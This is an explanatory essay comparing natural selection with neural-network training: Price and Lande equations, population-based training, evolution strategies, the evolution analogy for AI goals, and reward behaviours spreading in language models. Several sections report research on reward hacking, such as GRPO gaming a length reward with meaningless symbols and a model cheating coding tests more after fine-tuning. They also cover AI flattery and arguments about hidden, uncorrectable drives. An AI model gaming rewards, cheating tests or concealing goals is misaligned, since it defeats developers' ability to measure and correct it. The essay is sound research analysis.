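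The covariance term therefore does not distinguish a trait that helps from one that merely accompanies it. Suppose 20 of 100 bacteria carry a neutral variant, and only ten of those 20 also carry a beneficial mutation. Bacteria with the mutation leave two descendants each, and the rest leave one each. The next generation has 110 bacteria, of which 30 carry the neutral variant, so its share rises from 20 to 27.3 per cent. The covariance between relative fitness and carrying the variant equals this change, 0.073. The variant will spread through the whole population if the mutation does.

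Geneticists call this hitchhiking. It is usually less complete in species that reproduce sexually, because recombination exchanges pieces between a parent's paired chromosomes and can separate the variant from the mutation. The closer together the two lie on the chromosome, the longer they tend to stay together.

### Lande's equation

With several traits, biologists want to separate the ones that affect fitness from the ones that only vary with them. They fit a regression that predicts fitness from all the traits at once. Each coefficient β then gives the effect of one trait on fitness while the others stay the same. The change that selection causes is

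change in mean traits = G × β

This is Lande's equation, which Frank derives from the covariance term of the Price equation. G is a table of the traits' variances and covariances. Biologists generally use only the genetic part of the variation, because descendants do not inherit the rest.

Suppose that two traits each have a variance of 1 and that their covariance is 0.6. An extra unit of trait 1 raises relative fitness by 0.5, and trait 2 has no effect, so β = (0.5, 0). Then

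change in trait 1 = 1 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.5

change in trait 2 = 0.6 × 0.5 + 1 × 0 = 0.3

Trait 2 rises more than half as much as trait 1, although selection never acts on it directly. It would rise even if it were mildly harmful. For example, with β = (0.5, −0.2), trait 1 gains 0.38 and trait 2 still gains 0.10.

Traits can covary because a single gene affects several of them, which is called pleiotropy. A gene that speeds up growth, for instance, might lengthen both the arms and the legs. Traits can also covary because different genes are associated, as the neutral variant and the beneficial mutation were in the bacteria. Recombination can break this association by separating the genes, whereas pleiotropy lasts as long as the gene has both effects.

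### Overlapping gradients in place of genetic covariance

Frank writes gradient descent in the same form as Lande's equation, with the weights in place of the traits, the gradient in place of β, and the step size η in place of every variance. All the covariances are zero because each weight moves according to its own slope. On this reading, plain gradient descent has no correlated responses between weights.

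Correlated responses appear when the traits are quantities that the network computes from its weights. Suppose that expected reward J depends on the weights only through the quantities g₁, g₂ and so on, and let βⱼ be the slope of J with respect to gⱼ while the others stay the same. The chain rule gives ∇J = Σⱼ βⱼ∇gⱼ. Putting this into the earlier formula for shared weights gives

change in gᵢ ≈ η × Σⱼ (∇gᵢ · ∇gⱼ) βⱼ

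The overlap between two gradients, ∇gᵢ · ∇gⱼ, now takes the place of the genetic covariance. To reproduce the two-trait example, let g₁ = θ₁ and g₂ = 0.6θ₁ + 0.8θ₂, where θ₁ and θ₂ are weights. Each gradient has a length of 1, and their overlap is 0.6. If reward depends only on g₁, with a slope of 0.5, the step raises θ₁ by 0.5η and does not change θ₂. So g₁ rises by 0.5η and g₂ by 0.3η, the same pattern as before.

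These terms also distinguish two ways an unrewarded feature can grow. The bystander feature's growth in the earlier example is a true correlated response, because its β is zero and it gains only through a weight it shares with the coin feature. The wall feature in the coin game is, in genetic terms, under direct selection, because a larger wall readout makes the agent more likely to collect the coin and so the feature's β is positive.

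Shared weights are the counterpart of pleiotropy, but the formula has no counterpart for accidental associations between genes. If separate weights compute two features, the features' overlap is zero even when their activities agree closely from one level to the next, and each feature grows only through its own β. A single network has gradient overlaps without any population, whereas a population of identical individuals has no variance and so cannot respond to selection.

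Gradient descent also has no equivalent of genetic hitchhiking. A neutral variant spreads when the bacteria carrying it succeed, because they copy their whole genome. Gradient descent never copies a successful network, so the reward doesn't change a weight whose gradient is zero on every sample, however well the rest of the network does. Many developers add weight decay, which shrinks all weights towards zero, including this one.

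### Does selection follow the gradient?

In a simplified model, natural selection moves in the direction of the gradient on average. Suppose that a genome is a list of numbers and that fitness is a fixed, smooth function of them. A parent produces an exact clone and a mutant. The mutation m is tiny and equally likely to point in any direction. One of the two offspring survives, and the mutant's chance of surviving depends only on the difference in fitness, which for a tiny mutation is approximately ∇f · m. If the chance is ½ + k(∇f · m), where k measures the strength of selection, the average surviving mutation is

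average step = 2kσ² × ∇f

where σ² is the variance of the mutations in each direction. The reason is symmetry. For every mutation that points partly sideways, an equally likely and equally fit one points to the opposite side, so the sideways parts cancel. Along the gradient they don't cancel, because mutations that point uphill survive more often.

In Lande's terms, symmetric mutations give every direction the same variance and every pair of directions a covariance of zero. Frank assigns the same values to gradient descent. If mutations tend to change two traits together, the average step deviates from the gradient. The result also extends to large populations with recombination, provided fitness stays fixed and many small mutations spread or vanish independently. Real populations break all these conditions to some degree. For example, an organism's fitness often depends on its neighbours'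 traits.

Even when stochastic gradient descent and selection have the same average step, they can differ in which weights drift together. Suppose two weights have an expected gradient of zero, but each sample pushes both up by 0.01 or both down by 0.01, with equal probability. After 100 steps, each weight has typically drifted by about 0.1, and the two have drifted by exactly the same amount. In the mutation model, the average step is also zero, but the weights move independently. If each moved up or down by 0.01 per step, the gap between them after 100 steps would typically be about 0.14.

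The disagreement matters for features that receive no credit on average. When an algorithm uses raw rewards, the readouts of two features active in the same free levels receive the same random updates and drift together, even if the features compute quite different things.

The proof covers only the average direction of change in the original, simple model. Real selection also works through samples. If dry years favour deep roots and small leaves, and wet years favour the reverse, the average selection on both traits may be zero while a run of dry years moves them together. Someone could defend the comparison by adding this sampling to the model, but the proof would not cover the richer model. The result is also weaker than it sounds. Any method that compares performance at nearby points, and has no built-in preference for some directions, must move along the gradient on average if it moves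 consistently at all, because the problem contains no other direction. The result can therefore support a claim about where training heads under a fixed reward, but not one about drift, speed or the effect of large steps.

### When two parts must change together

The requirement that mutations be tiny can also matter. Suppose that a network contains two copies of a module, with settings a and b, and that performance is

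J = a + b − 1,000 × (a − b)²

Raising both settings improves performance, but any mismatch between them reduces it. Starting from a = b = 0, a mutation that raises a alone by 0.01 changes performance by 0.01 − 0.1 = −0.09, so selection tends to remove it. Raising both by 0.01 would gain 0.02, but a random mutation rarely changes both by the same amount. An evolving population might therefore keep both settings unchanged for a long time. Gradient descent starts raising them immediately, and by equal amounts, because the slope for each is 1 where a equals b.

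The contrast disappears when mutations are much smaller. Raising a alone by 0.0001 gains 0.0001 and loses only 0.00001, so selection favours it too. Once a small gap exists between a and b, each step of gradient descent changes the gap by −4,000η times its size, so a step size η above 0.0005 makes it grow instead of shrink. Gradient descent therefore has to take tiny steps along the narrow ridge, which makes it slower than the idealised picture suggests. But the steps still go in the right direction, so requiring two parts of a network to agree does not protect either of them from training.

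Selection has the advantage when two weights must change together to have any effect. In the two-layer network, a path's strength is the product of its two weights, w × v. If both weights are exactly zero, changing either one alone has no effect, so both slopes are zero and gradient descent leaves the weights at zero. A mutation that raises both weights to 0.1 gives the path a strength of 0.01, and selection can keep that mutation. In practice, training avoids this problem by starting from small random weights.

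### Features that pay off by changing later data

Natural selection and gradient descent differ more in how they treat delayed effects. Suppose a network forecasts people's behaviour and is updated after each forecast, and one of its features shifts today's forecast in a way that influences people and makes their behaviour easier to predict tomorrow. Today's update uses only the slope of today's error, so it doesn't credit the feature for tomorrow's improvement. Tomorrow's update takes the new data as given and measures only how different weights would have changed the forecast, so it doesn't credit the feature for having helped produce those data either. Gradient descent credits a weight only for the effects included in the gradient calculation, rather than trying out a whole network and keeping it if things go well.

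Reinforcement learning can include later effects, as with the door that leads to a free level. A developer can exclude these effects by counting only the immediate reward, which makes the training myopic.

Selection has no such cut-off, since the number of descendants reflects everything that happened to the parents. But a feature that leads forecasters to make their own data easier to predict can spread only if the benefit returns mainly to the forecasters that have it, or to their copies. If all the forecasters face the same people, easier data help those with and without the feature equally. Relative fitness does not change, so the covariance in the Price equation is zero. If the feature also makes today's forecast slightly worse, selection removes it.

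### Population-based training

Developers sometimes combine selection with gradient descent. Population-based training runs many learners in parallel, each with its own gradient updates. At regular intervals it replaces the worst-performing 20 per cent with copies of the best 20 per cent, then randomly changes settings such as the step size. Copying produces the covariance term of the Price equation, and the gradient updates within each learner produce the other term, the change between parents and descendants. Each copy includes all of the original learner's weights, so neutral features can hitchhike. A developer who trains several networks and keeps the best-scoring one performs one round of the same selection.

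In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether this outer layer of selection rewards learners for changing their own future data. They call an incentive hidden if some behaviour would improve performance but the algorithm would learn it no more often than by chance, even with unlimited capacity and experience.

One of their tests was a prediction task with two random targets. Both averaged zero, so the best forecast of each was zero. But if the forecast of one target exceeded 0.5, the other stopped varying on the next step and became easy to predict. A learner could therefore reduce its later error by accepting a larger one first.

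In the other test, an agent played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting earned half a point more than cooperating in the current round but reduced the next round's reward by one point. Always cooperating earned 0 per round, and always defecting earned −0.5. The inner training used REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, and counted only the current round's reward, so the agent was meant to defect.

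Ordinary training passed both tests. SGD almost never learned to sacrifice accuracy in the prediction task, and REINFORCE almost never learned to cooperate. When Krueger and colleagues added population-based training with large populations, learners often did both. The reward was unchanged, and gradient updates still pushed each learner towards defecting. But each learner had its own environment, so cooperators benefited from their own earlier cooperation, and population-based training copied them. Failures became more common with larger populations and more frequent copying.

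Agents cooperated even when copying happened after every round, which a longer time horizon cannot explain. Krueger and colleagues propose that the outer loop also responded to a correlation. A learner that is likely to cooperate now probably cooperated in the previous round too, and that earlier move raises its current score. Cooperating in the current round lowers the score, but it spreads because it tends to occur with earlier cooperation, much as a neutral or slightly harmful variant can spread with a beneficial mutation.

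They checked the two explanations separately. When a second REINFORCE algorithm replaced population-based training as the outer loop, cooperation appeared only if that algorithm summed rewards over more than one round. To isolate the correlation, they used Q-learning without an outer loop. This method estimates the average reward of each action and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. It too was meant to optimize only the current round's reward, but it cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs. Because an agent tends to repeat its last move, the estimates mainly reflected the difference between cooperating after cooperating, which earns 0, and defecting after defecting, which earns −0.5.

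Gradient-style training without a population is not necessarily myopic. In a given situation, REINFORCE samples its action at random, so cooperation and defection follow the same mix of previous moves. Q-learning averages over different situations, so it can credit an action for circumstances that merely accompany it.

To remedy this, Krueger and colleagues moved the learners between copies of the environment at every step, so that when one learner cooperated, the next one to arrive got the benefit. This context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training, as expected from the argument about shared benefits. But with only ten learners and copying after every round, the learners still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

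The remedy did not work well in a simulated news service where showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who disliked their recommendations came back less often. The recommender could therefore improve its accuracy by predicting clicks better or by changing who used the service and what they wanted. Population-based training produced more accurate recommenders sooner, but it also changed the user base faster and users' interests more. At equal accuracy, it caused more change only when accuracy was above 60 per cent, and less change when accuracy was low. The simulation had these feedback effects built in, so the experiment shows that the training method can amplify them but does not measure how strong they are in real services.

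### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies dispense with the gradient calculation altogether. At each step, the algorithm makes N copies of a network, adds a different random vector εᵢ to the weights of each, and scores them. It then moves the original weights by

α × (1/N) × Σᵢ Zᵢεᵢ

where α is the step size and Zᵢ is the copy's score after the algorithm subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation. The sum is an estimate of the covariance between score and weight changes, so this is the first term of the Price equation turned into a training method.

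How close the method comes to ordinary gradient ascent depends on the size of the random changes. *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (2017) explains that evolution strategies raise the average score of a cloud of networks around a setting of the weights, rather than aiming to estimate the slope at that single setting. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) summarises a result from that work, in which a network with nearly 167,000 weights trained with evolution strategies became more robust to random changes in its weights than one trained with small finite differences, which estimate the slope from tiny changes.

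*Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) proves that the difference between the evolution strategy's update and the finite-difference update shrinks to zero as the number of copies grows. Both updates use random changes of the same size. They differ only by the original network's score multiplied by the average of the random changes, which acts like a missing baseline and vanishes with many copies. The proof is compatible with the claim above because it does not show that a wide cloud gives the same update as a narrow one.

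Evolution strategies that use few copies of a model reintroduce something very close to hitchhiking. Each copy has random changes to every weight, so if one useful change gives a copy a high score, the update also adds that copy's useless changes. With few copies, the useless changes cancel only partly across copies, and recent work on language models uses about 30.

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, calculated the effect for weights that do not affect the task. Such weights follow a random walk, and after T steps d of them have moved a squared distance of α²dT/N. Their model, Qwen3-4B, has about four billion weights. With α = 0.00075, N = 30 and 100 steps, the formula gives a distance of about 87, and they measured 87.28. Nearly all the movement was therefore what one would expect if the weights did not affect the task.

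The same model was trained on four tasks in turn, once with an evolution strategy and once with GRPO, the policy-gradient method used in the random-reward experiments. The table shows how the models differed, including their scores on two tests outside the training tasks.

| Measure | Evolution strategy | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Distance moved after one task | 87.28 | 1.00 |
| Distance moved after four tasks | 173.00 | 1.84 |
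| Share of weights that barely changed | 2.1% | 87.7% |
| General knowledge after four tasks (77.5% before training) | 73.8% | 78.3% |
| Following instructions after four tasks (79.7% before training) | 81.9% | 78.4% |

Accuracy on the trained tasks was broadly similar. For example, when each method trained only on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, the evolution strategy reached 75.1 per cent and GRPO 74.5 per cent. The evolution strategy had more effect on other tasks. Averaged over three seeds, it shifted the model's output probabilities on other tasks 53 per cent as much as on the trained task, compared with 23 per cent for GRPO. The seeds varied a great deal, so the size of this difference is uncertain.

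It is less clear whether the extra movement destroys old skills. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports that performance on an earlier skill steadily worsened, and attributes this to weight changes about 1,000 times larger than GRPO's. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) objects that the finding comes from one model, one training task, one other benchmark and a small training set, so the model may have overfitted. In the experiments by Hoy and colleagues, performance on earlier tasks fell sharply after 300 training steps per task but stayed fairly stable after 100. The table also shows a gain on one outside test and a loss on the other. Large random changes to the weights need not cause large changes in behaviour, because many directions in a large network have little effect on the output.

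### Reward hacking under evolution strategies

Qiu and colleagues compared how the two methods exploit an imperfect reward. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions briefly. The reward depended only on how close the answer's length was to that of the shortest correct answer, so a wrong answer of the right length received the full reward. They ran each setting four times.

GRPO sometimes hacked this reward by writing a few meaningless symbols. This happened in runs with no penalty for moving away from the original model and in runs with a weak penalty of 0.01, but not in runs with penalties of 0.0167 or more. The evolution strategy never produced the hack, although it used no penalty and earned comparable rewards.

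They suggest that averaging over a cloud of networks makes such hacks harder to reach. To illustrate with invented numbers how this could work, suppose an honest policy earns 1 over a wide range of some weight, while a hack earns 10 in a window only 0.001 wide and nothing nearby. If the random changes to the weight have a standard deviation of 0.01, only about 4 per cent of the copies centred on the hack fall inside the window. The average score of all the copies is then about 0.4, below the honest policy's 1. Gradient ascent starting on the slope of the narrow peak would climb to 10.

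The experiment does not establish that this is the cause, and Qiu and colleagues say direct evidence is still needed. The two methods also explored differently. GRPO samples each token at random, so it can produce a rare string of symbols by chance and then reinforce it. In the evolution strategy, every copy wrote its most likely answer, so a rare string could appear only if a weight change made it the most likely one. Four runs per setting on a single reward are also too few to show that evolution strategies generally resist hacking.

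Even if the explanation is right, it covers only hacks that small changes to the weights would break. If the window in the example were 0.1 wide, nearly every copy centred on it would earn 10, and the evolution strategy would favour the hack too. An agent trained with the faulty sensor that rewards touching the wall would probably keep running to the wall after small changes to its weights. Nearly all its perturbed copies would then earn the reward, so averaging their scores would not discourage the behaviour.

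## What does human evolution show about the goals of trained networks?

Human evolution shows that selecting for an outcome can produce minds that want something else, so a trained network's goals need not match what its training rewarded. Evolution is much weaker evidence about how often networks acquire unintended goals, or which ones, because natural selection did not shape people the way gradient descent shapes networks.

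### From reproduction to ice cream

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a halt to the development of superhuman AI, make the best-known version of the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants.
2. The people it produced mostly want things that used to go with leaving descendants, such as sweet food and sex, rather than descendants as such.
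3. When technology gave people new options, they pursued those wants in ways that do nothing for reproduction, such as eating sucralose (a sweetener without calories) and using contraception.
4. Gradient descent also favours whatever does well in training, and many different sets of drives would do equally well there.
5. A trained AI will therefore probably want correlates of its reward. Developers cannot reliably predict which ones, or what the AI will do about them once it has more options.

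Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Thou Art Godshatter* describes the creatures one might have expected evolution to produce instead. They would care only about spreading their genes and would have no interest in sex with birth control. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point in *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was trained to steer toward?*, a page in the book's online supplement, where they note that the invention of sperm and egg banks caused no great excitement. They also imagine an AI that paints a barn red in training. Many combinations of drives would lead it to do this, and the differences between them would show only in other situations.

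*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, another page of the supplement, gives an example of a drive that outlasts its purpose. Gradient descent might build in a preference for code that uses memory elegantly because it helps an AI with some other goal, and the preference might remain after the AI has outgrown that goal. Yudkowsky and Soares offer this as an illustration, not a prediction, but drives can arise this way. Policy gradients reinforce whatever helps earn the reward, which is how the agents in the keys and chests environment learned to collect keys they could not use.

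The example from current systems in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* fits the analogy less well. The paper suggests that chatbots have acquired a drive to flatter users, comparable to a squirrel's instinct to hoard nuts, and argues that the training data do not clearly separate being helpful from being rated helpful. But if human raters sometimes preferred flattery to help, the reward did separate the two, and it favoured flattery. In that case the reward was wrong and the model learned what it measured, so better ratings would reduce the problem even if nothing else about training changed.

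The argument also combines the modest claim that a trained system may want a correlate of its reward with the stronger claim that knowing how a mind was trained reveals little about what it will want outside training. Hanson's review *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* puts the stronger claim at the centre of the book. Yudkowsky's example is ice cream. Aliens who knew that human taste evolved to seek energy-rich food might predict that people would crave bear fat with honey and salt flakes. *And it was surprisingly good* describes its author trying the dish and liking it, so the aliens would have been right that it appeals to at least one human, though wrong about what most people buy. Knowing how a mind was trained may therefore reveal the general kind of thing it will want, even when it does not reveal the particular object.

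### Did people depart from what selection favoured?

Some critics dispute the premise that people don't want what evolution selected them for. In Davis's dialogue *The Standard Analogy*, the optimist Simplicia points out to the pessimist Doomimir that fitness can be defined as whatever got selected. By that definition, even a farmer who breeds cows for milk is breeding them for fitness. If we describe the farmer as selecting for milk, we should describe nature as having selected people to mate, hunt, gather, find allies and avoid disease, and people still want to do many of these things.

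This fits Lande's equation, in which selection acts on particular traits. The traits that selection favours can also change. When factory soot blackened English cities, birds spotted pale peppered moths more easily, and dark moths spread. When the air became cleaner, pale moths recovered.

Critics add that contraception is a weaker example than it looks. People limited family size long before it existed, including by infanticide and neglect, and foragers tended to have smaller families than farmers. On this account, humans evolved to weigh children against other things they care about, and they still do so when they use contraception.

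In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares uses a thought experiment to argue against the view that people pursue genetic fitness. Suppose someone offered to kill you and use your atoms to build an entity that would spread your genes as effectively as possible. Anyone who valued genetic fitness above all else should consider this a superb offer, but Soares expects most people to find it abhorrent.

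The thought experiment is persuasive about what people value, but Simplicia could agree with all of it, because her point is about what should count as the target of selection. People missed the target badly if it was spreading genes under any conditions, but came fairly close if it was a set of behaviours that worked in ancestral conditions. The network equivalent of the first target would be maximising reward under any conditions, which few developers intend. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* makes the related objection that evolution has no goals, so any target comes from the observer.

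These objections undermine the view that human evolution almost totally failed to instil the intended goal. They do not affect the second step of the argument, because what people want still differs from the quantity that determined which genes spread.

### Pope's objection: two levels of learning

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope disputes the inference from people to networks. The essay is mainly about a predicted sudden jump in AI capabilities, but he applies the same reasoning to goals. Human minds come from two processes, one inside the other. Natural selection changes the genes slightly each generation, and within each lifetime a brain learns from its own reward signals and from errors in its predictions of what it will sense. Pope calculates that a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, at a conservative two per second. Culture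 passes on some of what the brain learns, but most of it is lost when the person dies.

Genes influence how a brain learns and what it finds rewarding, but they do not store the desires a person acquires. Gradient descent, by contrast, directly changes the weights that produce a network's behaviour, in response to that behaviour.

Pope concludes that comparing ancestral and modern people doesn't show how a trained system behaves in new conditions. To show that such a system misbehaves, one would have to train it in one environment and then move it to another. But each modern person's brain started learning from scratch in a world that already contained ice cream and contraception. Ancestral and modern humans are therefore like two separate training runs on different data, which would be expected to produce different results. Pope considers learning within a lifetime a more informative comparison,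 though he adds that this is a very low bar.

His objection implies that the sucralose example illustrates a wrong reward rather than goal misgeneralisation, in the terms used for the coin game. Sucralose triggers the circuits that reward sweetness, so a person who eats it learns to like it. The learning worked correctly, but the reward was faulty because sweetness was only a proxy for nourishment. The example is still a useful warning to developers who write rewards, but they can revise a reward within days, whereas selection needs many generations to alter a sense of taste.

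Pope's preferred comparison, learning within a lifetime, also produces attachments to things that merely correlate with reward. Someone who meets a friend at the same café every week may grow fond of the café and keep going there after the friend moves away. But such attachments are usually milder than the mismatch between human wants and genetic fitness.

Another reply is that Pope overstates how much of the mind is learned. In an answer to the LessWrong question *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), Steven Byrnes agrees that evolution mostly designed a learning algorithm. But he notes that other researchers, such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, give learning within a lifetime a smaller role, and he places Yudkowsky and Soares closer to that group. If genes specify many wants fairly directly, the two-level account fits people less well and the original analogy fits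 better.

The other reply, Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, reverses the comparison. It likens training the weights to evolution, and likens a lifetime of learning to what a language model picks up from its prompt while its weights stay fixed. Language models do have these two levels, but training scores the answers a model gives after reading its prompt, so gradient descent can correct what learning from the prompt produces. Natural selection can't correct what a particular person learns in this way. Pope's objection would be weaker if developers built systems that kept learning for long periods after training, with little supervision of what they learned.

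### Would a breeder do better?

Training a network is more like selective breeding than like human evolution, because a developer chooses both the tasks and the reward. No designer chose early humans' surroundings or decided which of them would reproduce. People bred wolves into dogs that are mostly loyal and friendly, and this counts as a success even though dogs don't try to spread their genes. In Davis's dialogue, Simplicia expects that dogs bred for intelligence as well as loyalty would still be approximately loyal when they began to surpass human intelligence.

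She also argues that training gives far more control than breeding. Nobody could breed an animal to speak perfect English, whereas developers can train a network on billions of examples of the outputs they want. Natural selection depended only on how many copies of a gene survived, so it constrained the result less than dense supervision does.

Doomimir replies that breeders are often surprised as well. Experimenters who selected insects for small populations got insects that ate larvae instead of breeding less. Selecting the hens that laid the most eggs in a coop produced aggressive hens that made their neighbours less productive. For example, suppose four hens each lay six eggs a week. If one starts bullying the others and they drop to four eggs each, she becomes the best layer in the coop, even though its total falls from 24 eggs to 18.

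Both cases show a faulty criterion. The bully is the best layer by the breeder's measure, and running to the wall satisfies the faulty wall sensor. The breeder could fix the problem by selecting whole coops for their total output. Bulldogs are a better example of an unintended correlate. Breeders selected for flat faces, not for poor breathing, but the same changes to the skull obstructed the dogs' breathing.

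Selection can also leave a trait free to vary because nothing in the environment tests it. A tiger is bright orange to human eyes, but its prey cannot easily tell orange from green, so the colour did not spoil its camouflage. Similarly, a developer may apply strong pressure to everything the tests measure and none to a property that matters later. More supervision of the same kind would not help, just as more levels with the coin beside the wall would not have taught the agent whether to follow the coin or the wall.

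Simplicia points out that neural networks favour simple functions among all those that fit the training data, which limits what they are likely to do in cases the tests don't cover. Her example is a network trained on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Researchers who examined its internals found that it had learned a genuine algorithm for modular addition. Doomimir accepts that such a solution could work far beyond the training examples, but he attributes this to the particular task and search method. If he is right, the outcome of human evolution also depended on its particular task and search method, and it cannot support a general rule that training for X fails to produce X. Simplicity also doesn't guarantee the intended result, because the simplest solution may be a shortcut.

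### Dogs that never get a biscuit

Ringer's essay *Models Don't “Get Reward”* points out that in ordinary reinforcement learning, only the training algorithm uses the reward, and the model receives nothing. This differs from the common picture of teaching a dog to sit by giving it biscuits, in which the dog likes biscuits and learns how to get more of them. Ringer instead compares training to asking 100 dogs to sit, breeding the ones that do and killing the rest. Eventually this produces a dog that sits on command, although no dog ever got a biscuit.

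This view makes the CoinRun result less puzzling. The reward favoured moving right throughout training, so the agent did not start with the goal of getting coins and then lose it in the test. Some arguments about deception also rely on the assumption that a model seeks reward simply because it was trained with one, which is unjustified on Ringer's account. A reader of the essay notes that developers could show a model its reward, but common training methods do not do this.

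The picture omits how gradient descent arrives at a model. A comment on *Optimisation selective versus predictive* points out that gradient descent has no pool of competing candidates. Neutral traits therefore cannot be carried along with selected ones, as they are when a breeder keeps a whole dog. The comment also notes that gradient descent and evolution both search locally and with very little foresight.

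Ringer writes that reinforcement learning will "obviously" exert selection pressure towards a model that pursues an internal goal highly correlated with reward, but this does not follow just because such a model would earn high reward. Training must also be able to reach it through a series of small changes. If half-formed versions of a goal-directed planner do worse than a few simple habits, gradient descent will strengthen the habits, and once the habits earn nearly full reward, little gradient is left to build the planner. Evolution faces the same obstacle. A complete theory of which goals emerge must therefore cover the starting network and the path of training as well as the reward.

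### The step that survives

The fourth step, that many sets of drives would do equally well in training, is the strongest part of the argument after these objections. Pope's two levels don't affect it, and neither does selection by a careful breeder, unless the breeder knows in which situations those drives would lead to different behavior. The step doesn't need support from human evolution, because the agents that ran past the coin demonstrate it in networks trained by gradient descent.

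The analogy is not enough to support the fifth step. The word "probably" makes the step a claim about frequency, but evolution produced human-level intelligence only once, by a method that developers do not use. The step also depends on the trained system having something like wants, and a bundle of habits may earn the same reward. Yudkowsky and Soares have other arguments for their conclusion that superhuman AI would be catastrophic. They argue that some unintended drives would stay hidden until a system had reflected on itself or built successors, and that developers would then be unable to correct them. These claims could be true even if human evolution were a poor guide to training, but they need separate evidence.

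Unlike the game experiments, human evolution can show that understanding why a drive arose does not by itself lead an intelligent creature to replace the drive with the purpose it once served. People who know that humans evolved to like sweetness because it signaled nourishment still enjoy sucralose. A language model that can accurately describe what its developers intended might therefore still act on a different goal.

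## What spreads through a language model when one behaviour is rewarded?

Rewarding a language model for one behaviour can strengthen related behaviour on prompts where it was never rewarded. The behaviour that spreads ranges from a harmless verbal habit to malicious answers on many subjects. How far it spreads depends on which features the model already had, how similar the training prompts are to other prompts, and how long training continues.

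### Goblins outside the nerdy style

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains a harmless case, in which the company's models began to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. There was a larger increase with GPT-5.4, which OpenAI traced to "Nerdy", an optional personality with instructions to be a playful and enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin". The average Nerdy response therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the average response without it.

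OpenAI then compared outputs from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that did not. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets in the audit, the reward for the Nerdy style tended to be higher for outputs that mentioned the creatures. Policy-gradient training makes a similar comparison when it calculates the advantage. The 76.2 per cent is a share of datasets, so it does not show how much higher the rewards were.

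The audit also leaves open whether the grader gave higher scores for the creatures themselves or for playful writing that often included them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "survivor features" for surface traits, such as wordiness, that still correlate with a high score after a grader has reduced many qualities to one number. If the grader scored answers higher for mentioning goblins, the word earned direct credit. If it scored them higher for playfulness, the word may have spread by accompanying a choice that earned credit, as "let me double-check" did in the earlier example. Removing the creatures from some answers and scoring them again would distinguish the two explanations.

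The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present. Yet as creature words became more common under those instructions during training, their frequency rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the instructions. We would expect this if training raised the word's score by the same amount in both settings. Suppose that "goblin" appears in 1 per cent of Nerdy answers and 0.01 per cent of others. Adding 1 to its score multiplies the odds by about 2.7 in each case, so the rates become roughly 2.7 and 0.027 per cent. The formula for shared weights allows this kind of growth on prompts that never earn the reward.

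### Reinforcement learning and reused outputs

OpenAI also describes a second way the behaviour can spread, through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers. Developers often reuse a model's outputs as these answers. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Further investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the same habit, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

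Training a model on a random sample of its own answers to the same prompts does not, on average, amplify a habit. Each word already appears about as often as the model would write it, so the expected gradient is zero. The habit grows only if the reused answers contain more of it than the model would otherwise write for those prompts. This can happen if developers keep the answers that a faulty reward scored highly, or if they generate answers under the Nerdy instructions and then remove the instructions before training.

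The evidence that reinforcement learning spread the habit is stronger than the evidence that reused outputs did. The rates OpenAI tracked during training show the habit spreading to prompts without the reward, while the data search shows only that reuse could have spread it further. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4. Its training began before OpenAI found the cause, so either reinforcement learning or reuse could explain the rise. OpenAI did not report a comparison between a model trained with the reward but no reused outputs and one trained on reused outputs without the reward.

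The company retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. For GPT-5.5, it added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and makes an exception for relevant uses. Such an instruction can suppress a habit without changing the weights that produce it.

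### Correct answers with suspect reasoning

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, described earlier, tested the effect of reuse alone. The experimenters trained GPT-4o-mini to imitate honest solutions it had written to coding problems under instructions to pass the tests at any cost. They removed those instructions for training, and the model cheated more often afterwards.

Faulty selection is an unlikely explanation, because the experimenters sampled ten solutions per problem, filtered out the dishonest ones with another language model, and then checked many of the rest by hand, removing two or three that the filter had missed. The reasoning was less clean than the answers, and in 20 per cent of the solutions they kept, it included a remark that one of the tests was wrong. But when a reader asked for ten random examples, one of the experimenters judged seven to be innocent,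 one borderline and two very suspicious.

The increase could have come from the visible reasoning or from subliminal learning, in which a model's outputs pass on a trait through patterns that seem unrelated to it. Subliminal learning works mainly between copies of the same model, so it cannot easily explain why removing the instructions also led to more cheating in the other OpenAI models. Subliminal learning may have added to the effect in GPT-4o-mini, where the increase was largest.

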